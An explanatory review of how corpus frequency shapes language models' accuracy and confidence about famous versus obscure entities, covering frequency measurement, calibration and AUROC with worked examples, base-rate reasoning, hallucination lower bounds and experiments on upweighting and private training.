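# How corpus frequency distorts language models' confidence about familiar and obscure entities

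## Corpus frequency, confidence and calibration

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. It learns to do this from a large body of text, its corpus, in which some people, places and events appear millions of times and most appear rarely. The number of times an entity, or a fact about it, appears there is its corpus frequency.

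Models answer questions about frequent entities more accurately than questions about rare ones, but their confidence, the probability they assign to an answer being correct, may not follow the same pattern. If a model is less confident about obscure entities, where it errs more often, users can tell which answers are doubtful. Confidence may also stay high where accuracy falls, or rise with an entity's fame whether or not the model has learned the fact in question.

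### Training and the long tail

Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model text from the corpus and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or a fragment of one) that comes next in the text. In post-training, they train it further to answer questions as an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

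*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey, describes pretraining as a process that tends to favor common facts over rare ones. Each occurrence of a fact changes the parameters a little, so the average push toward a fact is proportional to its share of the corpus, and later updates from more common material can overwrite it. Where the corpus has little on a particular person, the model can also reduce its training error by predicting something generic that fits most people of that kind. According to the survey, post-training can teach a model to hedge on obscure questions or decline them, because wrong answers reduce its reward. If both accounts are right, pretraining and post-training push confidence about rare entities in opposite directions, so the net effect has to be measured.

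*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) reports how often entity names appear in Dolma, the 11-terabyte public corpus used to train the research institute Ai2's OLMo models. The entities come from Wikidata5M, a subset of the Wikidata knowledge base. Among those with English names, about two thirds appear fewer than 1,000 times and only about 5% appear more than 100,000 times. Researchers call the rarely mentioned majority the long tail.

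Text typically mentions a few entities far more often than the rest. A capital city turns up in news reports, novels, timetables and addresses, while a village may appear in a gazetteer and little else. Readers' attention is even more concentrated. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 of the 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page (0.2%) drew a third of all river page views in 2024.

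### How researchers measure frequency

When the training text is public, researchers can directly count how often an entity appears in it. To study how models handle one fact stated in two directions, He et al. built a full-text index of Dolma. The compressed index returns the count of any string without scanning the whole corpus. Looking up 100 entities took 20 minutes, compared with 20 hours for an ordinary text search. Most entities have several names, so the team searched for every alias in Wikidata5M and added up the results. Otherwise, an entity that writers usually call by a nickname or abbreviation would look rarer than it is.

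Shared names cause the opposite error, making obscure entities look common. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a string count for the one in Argentina includes every mention of the one in the Grand Canyon. Braslavski and colleagues found 3,293 non-unique names among the rivers they studied, and the share of such names was higher among less popular rivers. The error therefore mostly affects obscure entities.

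Shared names can also corrupt the scoring of answers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, audited a test of 1,400 factual questions and flagged 89 as faulty, nearly all because the name in the question fitted more than one researcher or place. Most of the 89 were among the harder questions. A model that describes the wrong namesake is marked as confidently wrong, even though the question was at fault.

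How often an entity appears in a corpus is also a poor guide to how often any single fact about it appears. Florence is mentioned often, but mostly in text that has nothing to do with poets. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, therefore counted co-occurrence, the number of documents in which two entities appear together. For the question of where Dante was born, these were documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They used entity-linking software, which matches each mention to an entry in a knowledge base and so partly deals with aliases and namesakes. The run took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

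The co-occurrence counts are rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained the answer and another 27% had something relevant. The remaining 40% or so mentioned both entities but contained nothing relevant to the question. Even so, co-occurrence predicted accuracy better than the frequency of either entity alone, which no longer correlated with accuracy among questions whose two entities shared fewer than five documents.

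Most leading developers keep their training text closed, so researchers estimate corpus frequency with a popularity proxy, usually Wikipedia page views. Mallen and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, preferred page views because they are easy to collect, because linking entities across billions of tokens is computationally demanding or noisy, and because the training corpora of models such as GPT-3 were unavailable. But page views measure what people read, not the text the model learned from, which may have been written years earlier. The 2024 Spanish floods rank in the middle tier of disasters by page views for 2024, yet a corpus from before that year contains nothing about them.

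The number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on the entity is steadier over time. It measures how widely the entity is covered rather than how much is written about it, since a two-sentence page counts as much as a long one. Such short pages are common. For example, editors have marked more than half of the English pages on rivers as stubs, meaning that they are too short. Other researchers count the Wikidata entries that involve an entity or the hits that a search engine returns.

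These proxies can agree poorly with corpus counts and with one another. He and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.29 between Dolma counts and Wikidata counts, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) found a higher rank correlation, 0.58, between search hits and counts in BookCorpus, a collection of books that developers have used for training. Braslavski and colleagues found that English and Chinese page views correlated at 0.62 for rivers but only 0.16 for natural disasters, and concluded that popularity measures are "not interchangeable".

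Counts from different corpora agree closely. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to the same questions in five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A count from an open corpus is thus a reasonable guide to counts in a closed one of similar date and language, and probably a better guide than Wikidata. A weak proxy mixes famous and obscure entities together, so a study that uses one will tend to understate a real frequency effect, and a null result from it is only weak evidence that no effect exists.

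### Three forms of confidence

Confidence is more complicated in a language model than in an older image classifier, which assigns a probability to each label, such as "cat" or "dog". Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three ways.

When a model predicts text, it gives each possible next token a probability. The product of the probabilities of an answer's tokens is the probability of that exact wording. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.72. But one answer can have many wordings. "Florence", "Firenze" and "the city of Florence" divide the probability among them, so each looks less certain than the answer they share. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, add that post-training often skews token probabilities.

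Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Users can ask this of any model, including one available only through a chat window. But the model generates the number as text, so it may reflect how sure people in the training corpus usually sound on the topic.

The third form is agreement between repeated answers. A researcher asks the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and groups the replies by meaning. If seven of the ten give Florence, confidence in Florence is 70%. The method avoids the problem of wording but takes ten times as much computation. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

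A model's stated confidence can differ from its token probabilities. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers told a model that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model gave the 70% figure correctly when asked, but its token probabilities for heads and tails did not match it. A frequency effect may therefore appear in token probabilities but not in stated confidence, or the reverse, so it matters which one a study measured.

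Hu and colleagues also distinguish confidence in a particular answer from uncertainty, which concerns the spread over all possible answers. Two models may each assign Florence a probability of 40%. If the first assigns the remaining 60% to Rome and the second spreads it over thirty towns, they have the same confidence in Florence but different uncertainty.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because one right or wrong answer cannot show that 70% was the right confidence level.

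Suppose a model answers ten questions, with these results.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% | +15 points |
| 70% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 50% | +20 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | −10 points |
| All ten (average 72%) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% | +12 points |

Overconfidence is the average confidence minus the accuracy: 72% less 60%, or 12 points. A negative result would mean underconfidence.

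Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the direction of each gap. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the size of the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|

For the table, this gives 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 16 points. This is more than the 12 points of overconfidence because the underconfident bin at the bottom now adds to the total instead of offsetting the others.

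Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in 8, so AUROC is (11 + 4) ÷ 24, or about 0.63. Random confidence scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

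Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. If the model had given all ten answers a confidence of 60%, its ECE would be zero, since six of ten were right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, because every pair is a tie, and the user could not tell which four answers to doubt. A model can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. One that gives 95% to the six right answers and 90% to the four wrong ones separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but is overconfident by 33 points. Its ECE is 39 points if the two confidence levels fall in separate bins and 33 if they share one. Small differences in ECE between studies that use different bins therefore mean little.

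For frequency effects, the more serious problem is that opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose the model that gives 60% to everything gets four of the five questions about famous entities right, and two of the five about obscure ones. It is underconfident by 20 points on the famous entities and overconfident by 20 on the obscure ones, but its overall ECE across the ten questions is still zero. Because an overall calibration score can hide the distortion caused by frequency, the useful studies report confidence and accuracy separately by frequency.

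### What frequency does to accuracy

In a classic study, Kandpal and colleagues tested language models with public training text on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's entity. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

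This kind of correlation could arise if questions about rare facts were harder. Human results on a second set of questions count against that explanation, because accuracy was highest where relevant documents were fewest. But the humans were given the background text, so the comparison shows that the rare questions were no harder to read, without showing whether their answers were harder to remember.

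The retraining test provides stronger evidence than the correlation. The researchers trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a public corpus, then took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions (about 30% of the corpus) and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had previously had many relevant documents. It barely changed on questions that had had few, which the original model mostly got wrong. The model had evidently learned the answers from the deleted documents. Because the test removed all of them at once, it does not show how much each additional document improves accuracy, and the evidence for that is still the correlational curve.

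Mallen and colleagues reached the same result using page views to measure popularity. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions covering 16 kinds of relation, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and tested ten models on it. GPT-3 davinci-003, the strongest of them, answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, while accuracy on unpopular ones barely changed. The researchers then used popularity to decide when a model should look up an answer.

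Questions about which country something is in were an exception in their data, with high accuracy that showed no trend with popularity. Models could guess from clues in the name, and for relations with few possible answers they often gave the dominant one, such as red for a question about colour. A correct answer about an obscure subject may therefore be a guess, and guessing also produces wrong answers that look just as ordinary.

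These models are now old, and the results have changed with scale. The most informative recent measurement comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper distinguishes between encoding a fact and directly recalling it, which a plain accuracy score does not. A model encodes a fact if it can usually supply the missing piece when given the original passage up to that point. It directly recalls the fact if it also usually answers four questions about it correctly, two in each direction, without reasoning first.

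They then compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for rare ones, which narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. Four years on, the strongest models have stored most of the facts that early models lacked, and the remaining gap is mainly in recalling them. The rare facts in this test still come from Wikipedia, and from passages that survived strict filtering, so performance on more obscure facts is probably worse.

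Other tests of recent models find gaps of similar size. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) used multiple-choice questions. When the question included the entity's name, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above 98% on popular entities and about 78% on little-known actors.

When Braslavski and colleagues asked GPT-5 for open-ended descriptions of rivers, disasters and cars, Wikipedia supported 74–88% of its statements about the most popular ones and 50–63% of those about the least popular. Part of that difference comes from the checking method, because obscure entities have short pages and a true statement that the page omits counts as an error. Adding search results to the evidence shrank the gap for rivers from 24 points to 13. However, the extra text also lowered the scores of famous rivers, which suggests that it confused the automatic checker.

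Li's test covers more obscure entities. It sorts questions into seven tiers of obscurity and includes results for 201 models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The best models answer only about 22–28% of the last tier, which includes computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations. Li set the final tiers by checking which models of increasing size could answer each question, so accuracy falls from tier to tier partly because of how the tiers were made. The score also counts abstention, where a model says it does not know, as a wrong answer.

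Abstention and selective answering may explain an apparent exception to the link between popularity and accuracy. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares the facts that models produce about an entity with a reference set, grouping entities by popularity. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts for the least popular group and 39% for the most popular. The share of its own statements that were correct changed little, at 76%, 75% and 79% from the least to the most popular group. Possibly, a model that can choose what to say keeps its error rate steady by saying less about obscure entities, which would require some internal signal of which facts it has and lacks. Llama 4 Scout showed almost no effect of popularity on either measure, but it produced less than a tenth of the reference facts for every group, so there was little room for an effect.

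### Four claims about confidence

Lower accuracy on obscure entities does not by itself show that frequency distorts a model's confidence. For example, a model might correctly answer 85% of questions about famous entities and 63% of questions about obscure ones. If its confidence is also 85% and 63%, frequency has not distorted its confidence. If its confidence is 85% on both, the model is overconfident only on the obscure entities, by 22 points. The idea that frequency distorts confidence combines four claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

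- Popular wrong answers get too much confidence. Asked where a minor Italian poet was born, a model may answer Florence, with high confidence, because Florence is a common answer to such questions. This is an answer-side effect: the change in confidence comes from the popularity of the answer. Common answers are also often right, so a fair test has to ask whether the confidence exceeds what their accuracy warrants.
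- A familiar name in the question raises confidence. A model may answer a question about Dante's landlord more confidently than the same question about an unknown poet's landlord, though it has no information on either. This is a question-side effect, and it can occur whatever answer the model gives.
- Overconfidence differs in size between famous and obscure entities. This claim concerns the gap between confidence and accuracy, and the gap could be wider at either end. Confidence may fall too little as entities become obscure, or fame may raise it by more than it raises accuracy.
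- Models misjudge how common things are. A model that has read far more about plane crashes than about falls at home may overestimate the share of deaths that plane crashes cause. The error here is in an estimate about the world, and a model could make it while its confidence in ordinary factual answers was perfectly calibrated.

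## When a preference for common answers is justified

Whether any of these four claims describes an error depends on how confident the model should have been. When a model has no information about a particular fact, its best guess is a common answer, as long as its confidence is no higher than the answer's commonness warrants.

### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a piece of evidence justifies. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 8% becomes odds of 8 to 92:

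odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. The odds before the evidence come from the answer's base rate, which is its share of all cases of the same kind. A language model's counterpart to the base rate is the frequency prior, the probability the model gives an answer because the answer is common.

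In an invented league of 1,000 players, 80 (8%) were born in Los Angeles, more than in any other city. Someone asks a model where one player was born, but the model has learned nothing about him. His name is equally likely whether or not he was born in Los Angeles, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that he was born there stay at 8 to 92. The model should guess Los Angeles, the most likely city, with 8% confidence.

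A player's fame can be evidence of where they were born. Suppose 200 of 1,000 players are famous and the other 800 are obscure, and that 40 in each group were born in Los Angeles, the most common birthplace in both. The probability of being born in Los Angeles is then 20% for a famous player (40 of 200) and 5% for an obscure one (40 of 800), compared with 8% for all players (80 of 1,000).

| Group | Players | Born in Los Angeles | Correct confidence | Error at a flat 8% | Error at a flat 70% |
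|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 200 | 40 | 20% | −12 points | +50 points |
| Obscure | 800 | 40 | 5% | +3 points | +65 points |
| All | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 0 | +62 points |

Answering "Los Angeles" with 70% confidence is clearly overconfident, because that answer is right for only 8% of the players. To justify 70%, the model would need evidence about 27 times as likely for a player born in Los Angeles as for one born elsewhere, but it has no such evidence.

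Guessing the most common answer can be justified even when the model is too confident in it. Suppose Los Angeles is the correct answer to 80 of 1,000 questions, and no other city is correct as often. A model that always guesses Los Angeles gives that answer far more often than it is true, but it gets more questions right than it would by always naming any other city. Finding that a model gives popular answers too often is therefore weak evidence that frequency has distorted its confidence.

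### Calibration within groups

The flat 8% is a less obvious mistake. It is calibrated over the whole league because it is 12 points too low for a fifth of the players and 3 points too high for the rest, and these errors cancel out. Similarly, Kalai and Vempala (2024) mention in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day is "trivially calibrated" and of little use.

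A model is calibrated within groups if its confidence matches its accuracy in each group separately. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measures the shortfall from this standard as grouping loss, the extra error from giving the same confidence to cases whose true probabilities differ. For the league, one can score each forecast by its squared error, counting a birth in Los Angeles as 1 and any other as 0. The flat 8% forecast has an average squared error of 0.0736. Using 20% and 5% for the two groups lowers it to 0.0700, so the grouping loss is 0.0036.

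The same paper found that image and text models could be calibrated overall but underconfident for some groups and overconfident for others. For one image classifier, ConvNeXt, the grouping loss was larger than the loss from poor overall calibration. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the idea to language models, with some groups formed by popularity. At a given confidence, answers about popular entities tended to be right more often than the overall calibration curve indicated, and answers about long-tail entities less often. The flat 8% is wrong in the same directions.

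A fair standard requires calibration only within groups that can be distinguished using the information available to the model. If every player were his own group, the correct confidence would always be 0% or 100%, and only a model that gave every birthplace correctly would pass. Grouping players by fame is probably fair, since names that appear often in the corpus leave more trace in the model than rare ones.

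### The argument for following frequency

The case that a model is right to follow corpus frequency has four premises:

1. The model has no information about the particular fact.
2. Without such information, the correct confidence in an answer is its base rate among cases like the one in question.
3. The answer's frequency in the corpus matches that base rate.
4. Training brings the model's confidence close to the corpus frequency.

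Any of these four premises can fail, but if all of them hold, a model is justified in favoring common answers in proportion to their frequency, even if many of its answers are wrong.

Models are often only partly ignorant of a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro had encoded most of the rare facts in their test but directly recalled fewer than two thirds of the ones it had encoded. A stored right answer is evidence, so the likelihood ratio is no longer 1. If the model still chooses a more common answer, it has given that answer too much weight.

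The base rate depends on which cases count as similar. For an obscure player, the relevant rate is the 5% among obscure players rather than the 8% for the whole league. If the model also has information about his nationality, it should use the rate among obscure players of that nationality.

The match between corpus frequency and base rate is the most doubtful of the four, because people write about notable people and events more than ordinary ones. If each famous player's birthplace appeared 50 times in the corpus and each obscure player's appeared once, Los Angeles would account for 2,040 of the 10,800 statements, or 19%, although only 8% of the players come from there. A model that learned this share perfectly and applied it to every player would be nearly right about the famous players but 14 percentage points too confident that an obscure player came from Los Angeles.

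An answer's frequency also depends on the mix of sources in a corpus, so the same answer can have different frequencies in two accurate corpora. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that technical statements may be more common in scientific articles than on Reddit, and personal statements less common.

Users also don't ask questions in the same proportions as the corpus answers them. If they ask mainly about famous players, 19% is a better guide than 8%. They may also ask about a case because it is unusual. If people are half as likely to ask about a player when he comes from Los Angeles, being asked has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and the confidence should fall from 8% to about 4%. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question is probably rare in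 training text and may lead some models to a wrong answer. Their theory assumes that training questions and users' questions have the same distribution. They call this assumption unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the distributions differ.

The premise about training has better support, at least for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is right on only 60% of the questions where it is 70% confident. The model could reduce its training error by moving some probability away from its preferred answer on all of those questions. Pretraining should produce an improvement this simple, provided the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer.

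Tests on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters used four sets of questions and measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Calibration was unreliable in post-trained models and in those that reasoned step by step before answering. The argument from pretraining therefore does not carry over to these models, which are the kinds most people use.

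The mechanism probably also works less well for obscure entities. Separate corrections for famous and obscure players would reduce the training error further, but the benefit from each group depends on how much text there is about it. In the invented corpus, obscure players account for only 7% of the birthplace statements. Applying the famous players' rate to them adds little to the training error, so pretraining puts little pressure on the model to correct the mistake. Measuring calibration over a whole set of questions, as Nakkiran and colleagues did, would not reveal it.

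### Facts seen once

Even a model that followed its corpus perfectly would make more errors about obscure entities than about familiar ones. Kalai and Vempala proved that a calibrated model trained on error-free text will still generate falsehoods, at a rate one can estimate from that text.

Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger ate for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule can predict. The truth of "572 < 120,523" is not arbitrary, because it follows from a rule that a model can learn. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each training document states at most one arbitrary fact, that every stated fact is true, and that the model generates statements without a prompt. A hallucination is a generated statement that is plausible but false.

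A fact is seen once if exactly one training document states it. The theorem uses the number of these facts divided by the number of documents, not by the number of distinct facts. Suppose that of ten documents stating birthdays, six give Einstein's, two give a senator's, and the other two each give a different private citizen's. Two birthdays appear once, so the share is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, although they make up half of the four distinct birthdays.

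This share estimates how often the next document from the same source will state something new. If we treat each of the ten documents in turn as the next one, two of them state a fact that doesn't appear in the other nine. Statisticians call this share the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything not in the sample.

The rest of the argument takes two steps. A calibrated model generates new statements about as often as its source does, so about 20% of its output in this example would be statements absent from the training text. Among those, it cannot tell true from false, and the false ones are far more numerous. Nearly all of the 20% is therefore false. The full bound is:

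hallucination rate ≥ MF − Mis − 3e⁻ˢ ÷ δ − √(6 ln(6 ÷ δ) ÷ n)

- MF is the share of facts seen once.
- Mis is the model's miscalibration, from 0 to 1. It measures how far the probabilities with which the model generates statements depart from the frequencies of those statements in the source, averaged over statements to which the model gives similar probabilities.
- e⁻ˢ is an upper limit on the number of true statements per false one. When plausible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, this term almost vanishes.
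- δ is the chance that the bound fails, for example 0.01 for a bound that holds with 99% probability.
- n is the number of training documents, so the last term shrinks as the corpus grows.

For birthdays, this version is too weak to be useful at 99% probability. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right date, so the third term is 3 ÷ (364 × 0.01), or 0.82, which cancels any realistic share of facts seen once. Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger version in 2025 that also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". It reappeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With 99% probability,

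error rate ≥ share seen once − 2 ÷ W − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − miscalibration

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has and N is the number of training examples. The share seen once now counts questions that the training data answer exactly once. Miscalibration is again a gap between model and corpus, here in how much probability each gives to the answers that the model rates above a fixed threshold.

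Suppose the corpus has 100 million birthday statements and 20% give a birthday found nowhere else. The second term is 2 ÷ 364, or about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model would then get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong, if questions arrive in the same proportions as in the corpus. The theorem's upper bound shows that some calibrated model would get no more than about 20.1% wrong. By contrast, nearly all capitals of countries appear many times, so the share seen once is about zero and the lower bound sets no minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get capitals wrong in practice.

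The proof of the upper bound in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* shows how errors can cluster on rare facts without any miscalibration. It constructs a model that memorizes every answer in its training data. On any other question, the model outputs "I don't know" as often as the source would and otherwise picks a possible answer at random. If a birthday is missing from the data, the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. Its guess is almost certainly wrong, but the model is still calibrated because it gives that guess a probability of only about 0.3%.

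This model makes errors only on facts it has never seen. The number of facts it has seen exactly once indicates how many it has never seen, but it answers questions about the facts seen once correctly. Facts about famous people recur in the corpus, while many facts about obscure people never appear there, so the model is much less accurate about obscure people. Its confidence still matches its accuracy for both groups. A user who sees only a plausible but wrong date would call it a confident error, because the date looks the same whether the model gives it a probability of 0.3% or 99%. The fault is that the output doesn't show these probabilities, which are themselves correct.

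The theorem accounts for only part of the accuracy gap, because real models do not memorize everything they have read once. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy was still rising between 10 and 10,000 relevant documents, a range in which the constructed model would already have been perfect. The theorem also does not readily explain why early models often invented references to articles and books, since publications usually appear in several places and few of them should be facts seen once. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause of these invented references.

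### What the theorem assumes about guessing

The original theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so a preference among them cannot be useful. Birthplaces violate this assumption. An unfamiliar player is more likely to come from Los Angeles than from a particular small town, even if the corpus mentions neither as his birthplace. Kalai and Vempala allow for limited differences in likelihood by multiplying the third term of the bound by a factor that grows with those differences, which weakens the bound.

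Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that under the original assumptions a model could almost never say anything both new and true. They add plausible candidates, each with an intermediate chance p of being right, so the ratio of true guesses to false ones is p ÷ (1 − p). At 50%, a model makes one discovery per hallucination. At the 8% of the birthplace example, it makes about one correct guess for every 11 or 12 wrong ones.

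The researchers then trained language models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models recovered more of these answers when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A tendency to go beyond the training text can thus produce correct guesses as well as falsehoods, and the proportion of each depends on how good the model's prior is.

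Das and Srivastava show that giving up calibration is not enough to prevent hallucination, even if calibration leads to it. They assume, like Kalai and Vempala, that truths are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and prove that any model that generates statements absent from its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not help if the model keeps generating such statements, but ceasing to generate them does. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that never hallucinates because it uses a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

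The theorem's definition of calibration compares what a model generates with the text it learned from. This program is badly miscalibrated by that definition because abstentions are far more common in its output than in that text. Calibration in the ordinary sense compares confidence with accuracy, and the program could be perfectly calibrated in that sense by giving 100% confidence to the answers in its database. A model can therefore abstain more about obscure entities without becoming less calibrated in the ordinary sense, which is the one that matters to a user. Grading that rewards guessing discourages such abstention.

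### Tests with controlled frequencies

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theorem by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which choose each item in a sequence based only on the one before it. Each fact was a list of six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. A model can hallucinate by joining the first half of one true list to the second half of another.

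To vary the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, the researchers drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts recur many times and most recur rarely. Each model learned from 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

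The slope of one half is compatible with the theorem because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the share of facts seen once. But the slope means the share alone does not predict the hallucination rate. The numerical relationship between the two also varied across kinds of model and data, so Miao and Kearns treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

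They then fine-tuned two sizes of T5 and two of GPT-2, all of which are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The training text described 10,000 invented people, giving each a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. The share of biographies that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models learned faster and hallucinated less when that share was lower.

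A second set of experiments held the share of facts seen once fixed and changed the model's calibration by repeating some of the training examples (upweighting). In the bigram models, upweighting about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. Upweighting all of them had no effect, because their relative frequencies stayed the same. In the smaller T5 model, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by about 40%.

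Miscalibration rose at the same time and stayed higher. Miao and Kearns think the model became overconfident about the repeated facts and so generated them more often, which left less probability for uncertain statements, among which true and false ones are hard to distinguish. Upweighting therefore makes the model's output more truthful by deliberately distorting frequencies. However, the model may also generate the repeated facts where they do not belong. Its accuracy when completing prompts about particular people stayed about level, while a model without upweighting continued to improve slowly.

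The 40% figure is unlikely to hold for current chatbots. Most of them share GPT-2's decoder-only design, which reads text in one direction, whereas T5 has a separate component for reading its input. In both GPT-2 models, upweighting late in training increased hallucination, while upweighting at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. Doing both had little or no effect in any of the four models. All four are small by current standards, and the experiments changed only their fine-tuning, not the pretraining in which a model learns most of its facts.

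Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, studied a method with roughly the opposite effect. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can change a model and adds noise, so that the model does not reveal personal data. It also spreads probability more evenly over the next tokens. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles that included new ones about AI products, then had it write articles on the same topics. The source articles supported 32.9% of the model's claims before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with the stricter of two privacy settings. Privately trained models learned a fact only if it recurred several times, and under strict settings even frequent repetition was not enough.

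## Confidence in popular wrong answers

Upweighting and private training change how often a model states each fact, and therefore how often it is wrong. These changes don't show whether a model is too confident in a wrong answer because that answer is popular. An answer's popularity distorts confidence only if the model's confidence in popular answers exceeds their accuracy, and by a larger margin than for obscure answers.

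### How commonness enters a token probability

An answer's token probability depends both on how well the answer fits the question and on how common its words are. To separate the two, a researcher can compare the answer's probability after the question with its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is":

probability after the question = probability after the neutral phrase × fit

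The probability after the neutral phrase is a frequency prior. Fit is the factor by which the question raises or lowers it.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and whose options include a puddle and a whirlpool bath. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives "puddle" a probability of 1 in 10,000 after a neutral phrase, and that the question multiplies this by 20, to 0.2%. "Whirlpool bath" starts at 1 in 10 million, and the question multiplies it by 5,000, to 0.05%. The question increases the bath's probability by a factor 250 times larger, but "puddle" is still four times as probable.

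The word "bathtub" makes this worse because it is a good answer that is not on the list, and the model gives it probability that might otherwise have gone to "whirlpool bath". Holtzman and colleagues call this division of probability among wordings surface form competition.

Wording alone can reverse a model's choice. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". With "U.S. of A." in place of "USA", it gave "Canada" the higher probability. Both names refer to the same country, but "U.S. of A." is rarer. Researchers who measure confidence by token probabilities can therefore mistake an unusual wording for doubt. They can also underestimate a model's confidence about famous entities, because when an entity has many names, the probability is split among them.

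*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 was biased toward words that are common in pretraining text, a pattern it named common token bias. When completing factual statements, the model often wrote "America" where the correct answer was a rare entity. In another test, it sorted texts into 14 categories and chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". The categories were equally common, so base rates cannot justify this difference, although the model did not have that information. The model tended to choose categories whose names are more frequent in Google Ngrams, a database of word counts. The correlation was 0.67, which is a rough figure because there were only 14 categories.

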